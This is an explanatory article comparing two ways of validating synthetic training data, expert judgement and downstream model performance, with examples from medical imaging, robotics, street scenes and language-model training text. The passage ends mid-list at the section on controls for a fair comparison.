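# Validating Synthetic Training Data: Expert Judgement or Downstream Performance

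## What synthetic training data is and two ways to judge it

Synthetic training data is generated by a computer program, rather than recorded from the world, and used to train a model. Examples include a chest X-ray of a patient who never existed, a street scene from a driving simulator, and a question and answer from a language model. The program, called the generator, can be a generative model, a simulator or a set of written rules.

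Developers turn to synthetic data when real data is scarce, expensive or private. In medicine, the FDA's *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* lists as obstacles the cost of acquiring patient data, safety limits, privacy restrictions and rare diseases. Sometimes nobody has collected the data at all. *WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 704 open datasets of human movement that found none showing people with disabilities playing sport or doing everyday tasks.

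Synthetic data has no single agreed definition, as Khosravi, Purkayastha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis*. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, says in its glossary that synthetic data is generally intended to represent the structure and relationships found in actual patient data. In their working definition, the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute instead describe it as data generated to solve a data science task. Good synthetic data resembles real data under the first definition and is useful for its task under the second.

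Those are also, roughly, the two ways to judge synthetic training data. The first is expert judgement, in which qualified people assess the data before any model trains on it. To judge it by downstream performance, developers train a model on the data and measure how well the model does on real tasks. The two methods often, but not always, agree.

### How generators produce data

A simulator builds each example from explicit rules. Medical simulators encode known physics, such as how blood flows or how radiation spreads through tissue. The FDA runs research projects that pair digital patients with digital copies of scanners. *WheelPose* uses a game engine to seat a digital person in a wheelchair, animate them, pick a random background, lighting and camera angle, and render a picture. Since the program placed every elbow and knee, it can record their exact positions as labels with no extra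 work. One desktop computer produced 70,000 labelled images in about 12 hours.

Other image generators learn their patterns from real examples. Khosravi and colleagues describe the three main designs:

- A variational autoencoder compresses images into short numerical codes and rebuilds images from them. It is fast, but the images can be poor.
- A generative adversarial network, or GAN, sets two networks against each other: one produces images, and the other classifies images as real or fake. GANs make sharp images but can leave out whole kinds of case, a failure known as mode collapse.
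- A diffusion model adds noise to real images and learns to reverse the process, so that it can start from noise and end with a new image. Quality and variety are both high, and generation is slow.

GANs are still the most common generators in the medical literature. Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, reviewed 160 studies published between 2020 and 2025 and found GANs in 119 of them and diffusion models in 28. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* explains that, more recently, general-purpose AI models have begun to produce medical images from a typed description, without a dedicated generator having to be trained. Gopinath, Hoopes and colleagues (2024) stress in *Synthetic data in generalizable, learning-based neuroimaging* that the variety of any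 learned generator's output is limited by the variety of its training data.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of generating training text with a language model. In one, the model rewrites ordinary web pages, either as clear encyclopedia-style English or as questions and answers. In the other, it writes new textbook chapters from a few keywords. Both kinds of text are used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

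Synthetic text is also used in the later stages of training. Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Preference training uses pairs of responses in which the better one is marked, and shifts the model towards the kind that people prefer. An LLM judge is a language model that marks the better response in place of a human. LLM judges are attractive partly because they are cheaper. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has a lot of noise and little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise and a lot of bias. An LLM judge's mistakes tend to be in the same direction, so collecting more of its judgements does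 not average them out.

### Adding to real data or replacing it

Developers can add synthetic data to real data (augmentation) or use it instead of real data (replacement). The same synthetic data can work well for one use and badly for the other, so a judgement of its quality means little unless it specifies the use. Kang and colleagues, who trained more than 1,000 language models, found that rephrased web text on its own trained models no faster than ordinary web text, and synthetic textbooks on their own did notably worse. But a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary text reached the same prediction error as ordinary text five to ten times faster when the total amount of data was large. In medical imaging, Folguera-Profitós and colleagues similarly found that synthetic images generally fell short as a replacement for real images but gave modest gains when added to them.

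### Four questions for an expert

An expert who judges whether synthetic data is good has to answer at least four separate questions, and an example can pass on one and fail on another.

In a visual Turing test, experts judge whether images look real by marking each one as real or synthetic without being told which it is. In *Colonoscopic image synthesis with generative adversarial network*, four experts looked at 50 images of a type of bowel lesion, half of them synthetic. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and mistook about half of the synthetic images for real ones.

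How real a synthetic example looks is a poor guide to whether it is possible. Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Scorecard for synthetic medical data evaluation*, show synthetic mammograms with several nipples and chest X-rays with pacemakers in impossible positions. These images had scored well on automatic measures of similarity to real ones. For patient records, experts can write rules for what is possible. *Anonymization and visualization of health data and biomarkers* describes a filter that removes cases such as women with prostate cancer. An example can also be possible without looking real. Huang and colleagues asked 13 wheelchair users how hard each motion in their dataset was for them and how often they made it. The participants saw only an animated skeleton, which kept their attention on the motion rather than the appearance.

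Label faithfulness is whether a synthetic example matches its label. An image labelled "pneumonia" may be a realistic picture of healthy lungs, and a model that trains on enough of those will learn the wrong thing. The experts in the colonoscopy study also rated whether synthetic images showed the lesion's typical features, such as an indistinct border, a pale colour and a cap of mucus, and judged 76% moderate or better. About a quarter were therefore poor examples of their label, even though the generator's images had passed for real about half the time.

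One test, which matters most for text, is whether the data meets a written standard. In this field, a constitution is a written statement of the principles a model should follow, and developers can use it both to generate training data and to grade it. The AI company Anthropic introduced this approach under the name Constitutional AI, and Lambert credits it with starting the wider use of AI feedback. The checker, often an LLM judge, compares each response with the principles and doesn't consider whether a human could have written it.

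All four questions apply to one example at a time, but coverage, meaning how much of the real variety of cases a dataset contains, is a property of the whole set. A radiologist could approve a thousand images without noticing that they all show versions of the same tumour. Zamzmi and colleagues therefore score coverage separately, for instance by turning each image into a list of numbers and measuring how much space the whole set spans. Judging whether that span is wide enough still requires real cases for comparison. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) notes that the rarity and privacy concerns that lead people to make synthetic data also leave little real data to check it against.

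### Training two models and comparing them

The downstream test instead measures how the synthetic data affects a model's performance. In its basic form, developers train one model on real data only, called the real-only baseline, and a second model of the same design on the same real data plus the synthetic data. They then test both models on the same real cases. If the second model scores higher, they attribute the improvement to the synthetic data. To test whether synthetic data can replace real data, they train the second model on synthetic data alone.

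The test cases have to be new to the generator as well as to both models. If the generator trained on a test X-ray, it may produce a near copy. The second model then trains on that copy, which inflates its score. Khosravi and colleagues warn about this leak, and Folguera-Profitós and colleagues found cause for concern in how well many studies separated the generator's data from the data used for checking. A fair comparison also needs other controls, such as equal training time.

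To see how the scores work, suppose a hospital wants a model to spot collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It tests its baseline model on 1,000 held-out real X-rays, 100 of which show a collapsed lung.

| | Model flags a collapsed lung | Model does not flag one |
|---|---|---|
| Lung has collapsed (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Lung has not collapsed (900) | 90 false positives | 810 true negatives |

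Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model detects, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the model correctly does not flag, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 89%. A model that never flagged anyone would have a higher accuracy, 90%, even though it would miss every true case.

Most models of this kind give each image a score, and the developers choose the threshold above which the model flags an image. With a lower threshold, the model catches more collapsed lungs but also raises more false alarms. The AUC, or area under the curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

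Some models draw an outline around a tumour or an organ instead of giving a yes or no. The usual measure for these is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If the model marks 80 pixels, the expert marks 120 and they share 70, the Dice score is 140/200, or 0.7.

These scores hold only for cases like the ones in the test. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, is a particular problem in MRI. Gopinath and colleagues explain that brightness in MRI has no fixed unit and changes with the scanner and its settings, so even small differences can make a model worse. The usual check is external validation, which means testing on data from a site or population that supplied no training data. Equal scores on one test also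 do not prove that two datasets are alike, because models trained on real and on synthetic data can perform about the same even when the data differs a great deal (*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, 2026).

### How the two tests can disagree

Suppose the hospital tries two batches of synthetic images. The first comes from a diffusion model trained on the hospital's 200 X-rays of collapsed lungs. Radiologists cannot tell its images from real ones, find nothing impossible in them and agree with every label. But nearly all of the 200 originals show large collapses in patients who were standing up, so the synthetic images do too. The model trained on these synthetic images finds 80 of the 100 collapsed lungs in the test, the same number as before.

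The second batch is crude. A short program takes normal X-rays and paints on a dark patch with a thin bright edge, in many sizes and positions where air could collect. Any radiologist would spot the fake in a second. Yet the patches include small collapses low in the chest, which are typical of patients lying down and which the baseline kept missing. With these images added, the model finds 90 of the 100, and specificity stays at 90%. (Ten extra cases could be partly luck, so suppose that a second test on new patients gives the same result.)

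An expert who judged the images only by their looks would have kept the first batch and discarded the second. If the hospital had asked whether the air was in a possible place and whether the label was right, the same expert might well have accepted both batches. No question about single images would have revealed that the first batch repeated what the hospital already had.

This has happened in real experiments too. When Huang and colleagues used real photographs as backgrounds for their simulated wheelchair users, the resulting model scored 64.4 out of 100 at detecting people in real images. It scored 68.7 with the simulator's default textures and 69.8 with computer-made home interiors. They suspect that the photographs were too detailed. Human judgement did help elsewhere in the same project. Dropping the 10% of generated motions that wheelchair users had rated least easy and frequent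 gave a score of 69.4, compared with 69.0 for dropping a random 10%. But that gap is small and rests on one training run per dataset, and repeat runs on a similar dataset differed from their average by up to 0.2.

Gopinath and colleagues go furthest in abandoning realism. To train SynthSeg, a program that divides brain scans into anatomical regions, they start from a map of a brain's regions, bend it at random, fill each region with a random shade of grey, and add blur and noise. The images deliberately go well beyond anything a scanner would produce, so that the model does not learn to rely on one kind of contrast. SynthSeg trains only on these synthetic images but works on real scans from many different machines. The random greys don't make the brains themselves more varied, however, so a model whose maps all came from healthy adults may still perform poorly on scans of infants or of brains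 that disease has badly altered.

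## The case for expert judgement

Supporters of expert judgement mainly claim that someone who knows the subject should check synthetic data before any model is trained on it, to confirm that each example is possible and matches its label. Looking real is only part of this check, so the success of SynthSeg, which was trained on brain scans that no radiologist would take for real, does little to weaken their case.

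### What experts catch

Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, trained a diffusion model on 2,048 images of bone marrow cells to generate new images of each cell type. A pathologist then checked thousands of the synthetic images against seven criteria, including cell size, nucleus shape and the colour of the material around the nucleus. For example, a band neutrophil, a type of white blood cell, should have a horseshoe-shaped nucleus, while a segmented neutrophil's nucleus should have several lobes. Some synthetic cells had the wrong colour or the wrong nucleus and still scored well on standard automatic measures of image quality, which include no knowledge of biology.

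A common measure of this kind is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which runs real and synthetic images through a neural network and compares the statistics of its output. In *Observer-study-based approaches to quantitatively evaluate the realism of synthetic medical images*, Liu, Wolfe and colleagues (2023) note that the network has usually been trained on everyday photographs, so it is unclear how well it works on medical images. FID also gives only one score for a whole set of images. In *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs*, Barr, Karmur and colleagues (2025) found that their neck X-ray generator's FID improved throughout training. But when they looked through 27,000 of its images, they discarded 6,937, about a quarter, for gross faults such as a windpipe behind the spine. Earlier versions of the generator made more of the faulty images, so FID did track quality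 to some extent, but it could not have shown which images to discard.

Experts can also find wrong labels, as long as they don't see the label first. In *Clinical Evaluation of Medical Image Synthesis* (Gatoula, Diamantis and colleagues, 2024), ten specialists diagnosed frames from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. They recognised inflammation in 84% of the real frames that showed it, but in only 59% of the synthetic frames labelled as showing it. The set had only about a dozen frames of each kind, and the gap disappeared in a later round with other frames, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Separate ratings can distinguish such faults from poor image quality. In *A Critical Assessment of Generative Models for Synthetic Data Augmentation*, a chest radiologist rated each synthetic X-ray on one scale for overall quality, including anatomy, and on another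 for how typical the pneumonia looked.

Developers can also use an expert's verdicts to improve the generator. To save time, the pathologist in the bone marrow project recorded only a yes or no for each image. Sun and colleagues trained a second model to predict those verdicts, adding real images with scrambled labels so that it would also detect realistic but mislabelled cells. They then trained the generator further, penalising images that the second model predicted the pathologist would reject. The new images were more varied, more plausible to experts and more useful for training other models. A poor downstream score would have given the developers much less information for improving the generator.

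Experts can judge synthetic data even when there is no large test set of real data. Vats, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating clinical diversity and plausibility of synthetic capsule endoscopic images*, generated sequences of frames in which a disease gets steadily worse, but had no real sequences of this kind for comparison. Six experts still judged 22 of the synthetic sequences and rated their plausibility 3.7 out of 5 on average. Expert judgement is also useful for rare diseases, where a hospital may have too few real cases for a test set.

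A dataset's future uses may also be unknown. Barr and colleagues published their remaining 20,063 X-rays before training any model on them, so that others could use them to locate landmarks, outline bones or classify disease. A good score on one of those tasks would not show that the X-rays suit the other two, but a misplaced windpipe is hard to accept for any of them.

### A visual Turing test, step by step

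The visual Turing test is the best-known form of expert judgement, but it is easy to run badly. The organisers should draw their sample of real and synthetic images at random, because results for hand-picked images don't carry over to the rest. Screening images before sampling also limits how widely the result applies. Barr and colleagues removed X-rays with impossible anatomy before they drew their sample, so their result holds only for a set that people have already screened. They had also shrunk every X-ray to 256 by 256 pixels, which removes fine detail that a reader might have used.

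Readers should also be blinded to each image's source and to the number of synthetic images. The mix of real and synthetic images can change the result. In the study by Gatoula and colleagues, specialists caught 70% of the synthetic frames when half of the frames were real, but only 47% when all 50 were synthetic and nobody had told them so. Having real frames for comparison probably helped.

The organisers also have to decide whether to warn readers that some images are synthetic. Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries with and without a warning, in a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026. Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints the abstract. The radiologists first rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave diagnoses, unaware that ChatGPT had made half of them. Seven of the 17 noticed AI-generated images without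 a warning, and press reports cite this share of radiologists as 41%. After a warning, the radiologists told real from synthetic with 75% accuracy (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%). They then judged another 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, a diffusion model that Stanford researchers built for chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 70% (62% to 78%), and the difference between the two generators could be chance (p = 0.07).

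Individual radiologists' accuracy on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, an account by RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal. Their experience ranged from 0 to 40 years and was not linked to accuracy, though specialists in bones and joints did better than the others.

*Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) lists the most common clues that a radiograph is synthetic. Bones were too smooth, with an outer layer of even thickness, in 47% of cases. The grain was too uniform in 35%, and soft tissue looked slightly wrong in 30%. Healthcare in Europe's *Real or fake?* shows three synthetic fractures with unusually clean lines, one of which breaks only one side of the bone. Uniform grain might do little harm to a model that learns to find fractures, but fractures that are all clean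 could do more if the model then misses ragged ones. Readers who answer only "real" or "synthetic" don't reveal which kind of fault they saw, so organisers should also ask for reasons.

Researchers should also ask experts to explain their judgements of real images, to learn how often they report flaws that aren't there. When Gatoula and colleagues showed specialists 50 frames, all real, the specialists called the anatomy unrealistic in 11% of their judgements.

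As in the collapsed-lung example, overall accuracy can mislead when one kind of image is much more common than the other. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, 80% of the images were synthetic. The four radiologists caught 45% of the synthetic X-rays and accepted 92% of the real ones, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

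Finally, the organisers check whether readers agree on which images are synthetic. The usual measure is kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Among the same four radiologists, kappa was 0.31 for X-rays that a model had made from a text description alone and 0.13 for those made by altering a real X-ray. Vats and colleagues found agreement of 0.17 among eight experts on a similar measure, although two from the same institution reached 0.83.

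Low agreement among expert readers may mean that they are all guessing, or that each notices different faults. In the second case, adding readers makes their combined verdict more reliable. In *An Image Turing Test on Realistic Gastroscopy Images*, the reliability of the combined verdict was 0.74 for all 19 endoscopists but below 0.3 for subgroups of three and four.

### When readers cannot tell the difference

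*Conditional Latent Diffusion for Controllable Palpebral Conjunctiva Image Generation Toward Hemoglobin Assessment* (Alhjori, Alharbi and Alowidi, 2026) reports a test of synthetic images of the eyelid's lining, which is paler in people with anaemia. Two clinical experts each judged 20 images, ten real and ten synthetic. One got 10 right (50%) and the other 12 (60%). The researchers concluded that neither could reliably tell real images from synthetic ones, though they call the evidence preliminary and want larger studies.

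A score of 12 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. That range includes both 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and 75%, the average of the warned radiologists in the *Radiology* study. For the expert with ten right, the interval is about 27% to 73%. A reader must get at least 15 of the 20 images right before a standard test rules out guessing, and someone whose true accuracy was 75% would fall short of that nearly 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from guessing, the organisers would need about 200 images.

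In a study by Vats and colleagues, one expert was right on 57% of 100 images, which counted as chance on the standard test. Another was right on 58% of 262 images, which counted as a real ability to spot synthetic frames. The results differed because the second expert had judged far more images.

To show that readers cannot tell synthetic examples from real ones, the organisers have to start by assuming that readers can, and then look for evidence against it. They decide beforehand how much accuracy they would tolerate, say 60%, and collect enough judgements for the whole confidence interval to fall below that figure.

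Even a large test can miss a difference that most readers perceive, because their average score can be near 50% if they interpret the difference in opposite ways. The eight experts in the study by Vats and colleagues were right in 53% of 1,024 judgements, which is close to guessing. Six of them also ranked sets of four frames, two real and two synthetic, from most to least realistic. If they had seen no difference, they would have ranked a synthetic frame first about half the time. Two of them ranked one first in 81% of the sets, although both had scored near 50% on single images. The expert who could spot synthetic frames ranked one first in only 30%. Some readers apparently noticed a difference and took it for a sign of realism, which fits Tordjman's remark that synthetic X-rays often look "too perfect".

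Another weakness of the eyelid images is that they may add little that is new. Alhjori and colleagues made them by adding a little noise to real photographs and then removing it. At the noise level they chose, the results scored 0.967 for structural similarity to their originals, where 1 means identical. The images look real because they are nearly copies. Even so, a simple program that used only the balance of coarse and fine detail told synthetic images from real ones 62% of the time.

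### Better tests

Liu and colleagues recommend a forced choice, in which the reader sees a real and a synthetic image side by side and has to pick the real one. When images are shown one at a time, a suspicious reader and a trusting one can get different scores even if they are equally good at telling real from synthetic. A forced choice largely removes this problem because each answer is a comparison. The share of correct answers also equals the reader's AUC for separating real from synthetic images.

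An AUC of 0.5 doesn't prove that two sets of images are alike. An observer that looks only at average brightness will be right half the time if the synthetic images are as bright as the real ones, even if every synthetic heart is on the wrong side of the chest. Human experts use much more than brightness, but they don't use everything in the image, so they can also miss differences.

The exception is the ideal observer, a mathematical construct that uses all the statistical information in an image. For each image f, it computes how much more likely the image is among real images than among synthetic ones:

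Λ(f) = q_real(f) / q_syn(f)

In a forced choice, it picks the image with the higher ratio. Liu and colleagues show that its AUC is, to a close approximation,

AUC ≈ ½ + ½ erf(√(2D)), where D = −ln ∫ √(q_real(f) · q_syn(f)) df

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. D is the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap. D is 0 only when they match exactly, which gives an AUC of 0.5. When D is 0.1, the AUC is already about 0.74. Nobody can compute D directly for real scans, because their true distribution is unknown. Liu and colleagues also warn against applying the formula to human scores.

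A visual Turing test can show that synthetic images differ from real ones, but it can't show that they match. No reader can outperform the ideal observer, so if experts reliably pick the real image 70% of the time, the two sets must differ. If they pick it only 50% of the time, the sets may be identical or may differ in ways that experts don't see.

In their own experiment, Liu and colleagues gave six readers 50 pairs of PET scans of lung cancer. The readers' scores ranged from 44% to 58%. The paper reports a total of 164 right answers out of 300, or 55%, although the individual scores add up to 156. The readers also rated their confidence, which was high for 43% of their right answers and 25% of their wrong ones, so it was only a weak sign that an answer was right. Developers can still use these ratings to find the worst images, which are the ones that experts confidently identify as synthetic.

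The comparison was harder in the neck X-ray study, where each set contained one real image and three synthetic ones. Eight experts judged 50 sets each and found the real X-ray in 29% of them, where guessing would give 25%. Kappa was only 0.06. If the 400 judgements were independent, the 95% interval would be about 25% to 34%. If the experts guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they would have known it in about 5% of the sets, or about 11% at the top of the interval. This is much stronger evidence than the eyelid study offers, though only for screened and shrunken images.

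Side-by-side viewing can expose faults that radiologists miss in single images. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists looked again at altered X-rays they had mistaken for real, each now shown beside a real X-ray with the same disease. They identified the synthetic one 79% of the time for one generator and 84% for the other.

Controls make a result near chance easier to interpret. In *Gastrointestinal endoscopic image style transfer using EndoStyle*, 22 endoscopists watched a video from a colonoscopy and chose which still images came from the same examination. They accepted 89% of the images that did, 12% of images from other examinations and 86% of images that a program had converted to match. That they rejected most of the wrong images shows they were paying attention and could do the task. The eyelid study had no such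 control.

*Classifier-Derived Guidance for Diffusion-Based Medical Dataset Distillation* proposes a protocol that puts less weight on telling real images from synthetic ones. Expert readers would first look for impossible structures and visible faults without seeing the label. They would then name the disease or cell type, or answer "uncertain", and the researchers would compare their answers with the intended labels. The researchers would fix the sample size and rating criteria in advance. This protocol is probably a more useful test of training data than asking whether images look real, since realism ratings may not predict how well an image trains a model.

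### Seeing the whole set

Gatoula and colleagues showed their ten specialists groups of ten frames and asked how diverse and how realistic each group was. This addresses critics' objection that experts look at one image at a time and so cannot notice repetition across a dataset. Half of the 60 groups were real and the rest came from six generators. The specialists rated normal frames from CycleGAN as diverse, but they rated none of its frames as realistic. A purely statistical measure of variety might have given CycleGAN a high score despite its unrealistic frames.

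The same specialists rated most groups of real frames "not diverse", which shows that ten frames reveal little about coverage. If a kind of lesion makes up 2% of real cases, a random group of ten will contain no example of it 82% of the time. Its absence from one group is therefore almost no evidence of a gap, and the specialists would not notice if a generator never produced it.

Experts can do better by first listing the kinds of case the dataset should contain, so that developers can count the synthetic examples of each. The bone marrow project came close to this. Its original labels put band and segmented neutrophils in one class, so counting by label could not have shown that either was missing. The pathologist marked which was which, and Sun and colleagues used these marks to train the generator to produce each kind on request.

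An expert's list covers only what the expert thinks of. A radiologist asked to list types of collapsed lung might well forget small collapses in patients who are lying down. The gap will become clear if a model keeps missing these collapses in testing, provided that the test set includes some.

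## The case for downstream performance

Developers make training data to change a model, so supporters of the downstream test judge the data by how it changes the model. They regard realism, plausibility and variety as indirect evidence of how well a model will perform after training. Developers have little need for this evidence if they can train the model and measure its performance.

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, add that a generator is hard to evaluate without knowing what it will be used for. A speech synthesiser should sound as natural as possible, even if it has only a few voices. A transcription program needs a model of speech that covers every voice, including muffled ones, so a generator that produced a single perfect voice would suit the synthesiser but not the transcription program.

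### Train on synthetic, test on real

Some data is hard to judge by eye at all. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, generated readings from bedside monitors in intensive care, which can look random to anyone without medical training. To check them, they proposed a procedure that they named "train on synthetic, test on real":

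1. Split the real patients into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the generator on the training set only.
3. Give the generator the training patients' labels and have it produce synthetic records to match.
4. Train a classifier on the synthetic records.
5. Score the classifier on the real test patients, and compare it with one trained on the real training set.

The data covered four vital signs during the first four hours of 17,693 patients' stays. The classifier had to predict seven kinds of emergency in the next hour, such as a heart rate above 100. Across the seven tasks, its AUC ranged from 0.96 to 0.99 with real training data and from 0.84 to 0.96 with synthetic data. The loss was larger on the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to rare positives. For very high blood pressure, which affected about 5% of patients, that score fell from 0.86 to 0.42, where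 guessing would give 0.05.

Hyland and colleagues also trained a more private generator by limiting how much it could learn from any one patient. Its records looked less realistic and had too many extreme values, and a doctor who inspected them might well have rejected them. Yet the AUC still ranged from 0.78 to 0.90. Hyland and colleagues suggest that the errors did little harm because all the tasks involved predicting extreme values.

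Ravuri and Vinyals applied the same idea to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced every training photograph with a synthetic image of the same class, trained a classifier and measured its accuracy on real photographs. This accuracy, which they call the classification accuracy score, was 73% for real training images, 55% for images from a generator called VQ-VAE-2 and 43% for images from BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN of the time. FID ranked the two generators in the opposite order, with scores of 38 for VQ-VAE-2 and 12 for BigGAN-deep (lower is better).

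BigGAN-deep has a setting that trades variety for image quality. At the lowest-variety setting, its images scored higher than real photographs on the Inception Score, which rewards images that a classifier recognises with confidence, but a classifier trained on those images was right only 5% of the time.

A single downstream score does not show what is wrong with the images, but breaking it down by class gives some idea. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised no real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas, so the developers knew which images to look at first. A high score can also mislead. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator that memorises its training set would score as well as the real data.

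Better-looking synthetic images are not necessarily better training data. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with only the class name as a prompt. A classifier trained on real photographs reached 73.0% accuracy on real test images. Classifiers trained on the synthetic images did worse, and their accuracy tended to be lower when the images came from newer models.

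The newer models follow prompts more closely, but they tend to produce narrow variations on one attractive picture. Classifiers trained on real photographs recognised the synthetic images fairly easily, which suggests that the images were individually good examples. However, the set as a whole covered too little of the real variety. Detailed captions restored much of that variety and improved accuracy, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues had to write them from real photographs, which developers who need synthetic data may not have. Even with these captions, fine texture remained poor.

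### Data that nobody would mistake for real

Robotics had an early success with training data that was not meant to look realistic. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. They trained networks on pictures from a crude simulator and randomised almost everything in them: the objects, the lights, the camera position and the surface patterns, which were plain colours, gradients and checks. The idea behind this method, called domain randomisation, is that if the simulated scenes vary enough, the real world should appear to the network as one more variation.

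On 480 real images, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. A robot that used two of the best networks picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy depended on variety in the training images, and fell sharply when they had fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. When Tobin and colleagues left stray objects out of the training scenes, the average error on cluttered tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. But they did not train a network on realistic images for comparison, so their result shows that realism was unnecessary for this task but doesn't show that it would have done harm.

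That comparison exists for SynthSeg, the brain-scan program that trains on randomly coloured maps of the brain. In *SynthSeg* (2021), Billot, Greve and colleagues describe how it sets the contrast. For each new training image, the program draws an average brightness μ and a spread σ for every region k of the brain, then fills in the region point by point:

μₖ ~ Uniform(0, 255), σₖ ~ Uniform(0, 35), brightness ~ Normal(μₖ, σₖ²)

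In T1 scans, a common type of MRI, white matter is normally brighter than grey matter. A network that trains only on T1 scans can learn to rely on this, and it will then fail on scan types that reverse the order. In SynthSeg's training images, white matter has the higher average brightness only half the time, so the network can't identify a region by its brightness. It has to use the regions' shapes and relative positions, which stay constant from image to image.

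SynthSeg was slightly less accurate than networks trained on real scans when tested on familiar data, but more accurate on unfamiliar data. On T1 scans from the collection that supplied some of its training data, its Dice score was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for networks trained on real T1 scans. On four other collections of T1 scans, it scored an average of 0.025 higher than a network of the same design trained on real scans. It scored between 0.76 and 0.86 on five other types of scan, including CT. It had the best or joint best score on all nine unfamiliar collections, even against methods that adapt to each new type of scan.

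Small leads among the higher scores mean little, because a different program, which is imperfect, produced most of the reference outlines. Billot and colleagues treat scores above 0.85 on those collections as equally good. The leads on two harder types of scan are more convincing. On FLAIR, a type of MRI, the score was 0.78 against 0.73 for the best rival, and on CT it was 0.76 against 0.71, although there were only six CT scans.

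Billot and colleagues also trained versions of SynthSeg on more realistic images, matching either the resolution of the scans in each test or both their resolution and contrast. Despite being tailored to the test scans, the versions matched on resolution scored an average of 1.4 Dice points lower than the original, and those matched on both scored 2.6 points lower. This is the most direct evidence that realism itself can reduce performance, since the network design and the brain maps stayed the same.

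The anatomy, unlike the contrast, was realistic, because every map came from a real brain and the program deformed it only moderately. Adding 1,000 maps made automatically from scans of other people, some with Alzheimer's disease, raised scores by about 2 points on collections of scans from older and ill patients. Scores rose by 4.7 points for the 30 brains with the most enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain.

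### When realism helps

Results for street scenes suggest the opposite. In *Synscapes*, Wrenninge and Unger (2018) made 25,000 synthetic street images with the light-simulation methods that film studios use, and imitated the blur and noise of a real camera. They trained two network designs on these images and, separately, on each of two older datasets, Synthia and one from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks then labelled every pixel of real street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset as road, car, person and so on. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over 19 classes and multiplied by 100.

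| Training images | DeepLab network | FRRN network |
|---|---|---|
| Synscapes | 50.4 | 45.2 |
| Grand Theft Auto V | 32.2 | 20.9 |
| Synthia | 32.7 | 21.8 |
| Real streets (Cityscapes) | 76.6 | 68.3 |

Wrenninge and Unger see this result as strong evidence for realism, and credit accurate light, geometry and camera effects. But Synscapes also has more varied scenes, because a program built a new street for every image and varied the weather, traffic and road width independently. Wrenninge and Unger also designed the dataset to resemble Cityscapes. They did not change realism, variety and resemblance to Cityscapes one at a time, so nobody can tell from the scores how much each contributed.

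The resemblance to Cityscapes probably mattered a good deal. On KITTI, another collection of real street photographs, a network that learned to detect cars and pedestrians from Synscapes alone scored 0.09, compared with 0.46 for one trained on KITTI. Wrenninge and Unger attribute the low score to having modelled their images on Cityscapes. Much of the useful realism may therefore have been specific to Cityscapes.

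Streets and brains may also need different kinds of realism. A brain region keeps much the same shape however the scanner changes its brightness, so a network can find it by shape alone. Grass, foliage and road surfaces have no fixed shape, so a network probably has to recognise them by texture, in which case false textures would teach it the wrong thing. The poor textures that Adamkiewicz and colleagues found in recent image generators fit this explanation, though no one has tested it on these two datasets. Supporters of the downstream test see the contrast as a reason to train a network and measure its performance, since a rule such as "more realistic is better" would have been right for streets and wrong for brains.

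### Controls for a fair comparison

A model can beat the real-only baseline for reasons other than good synthetic data. A fair comparison needs at least these controls:

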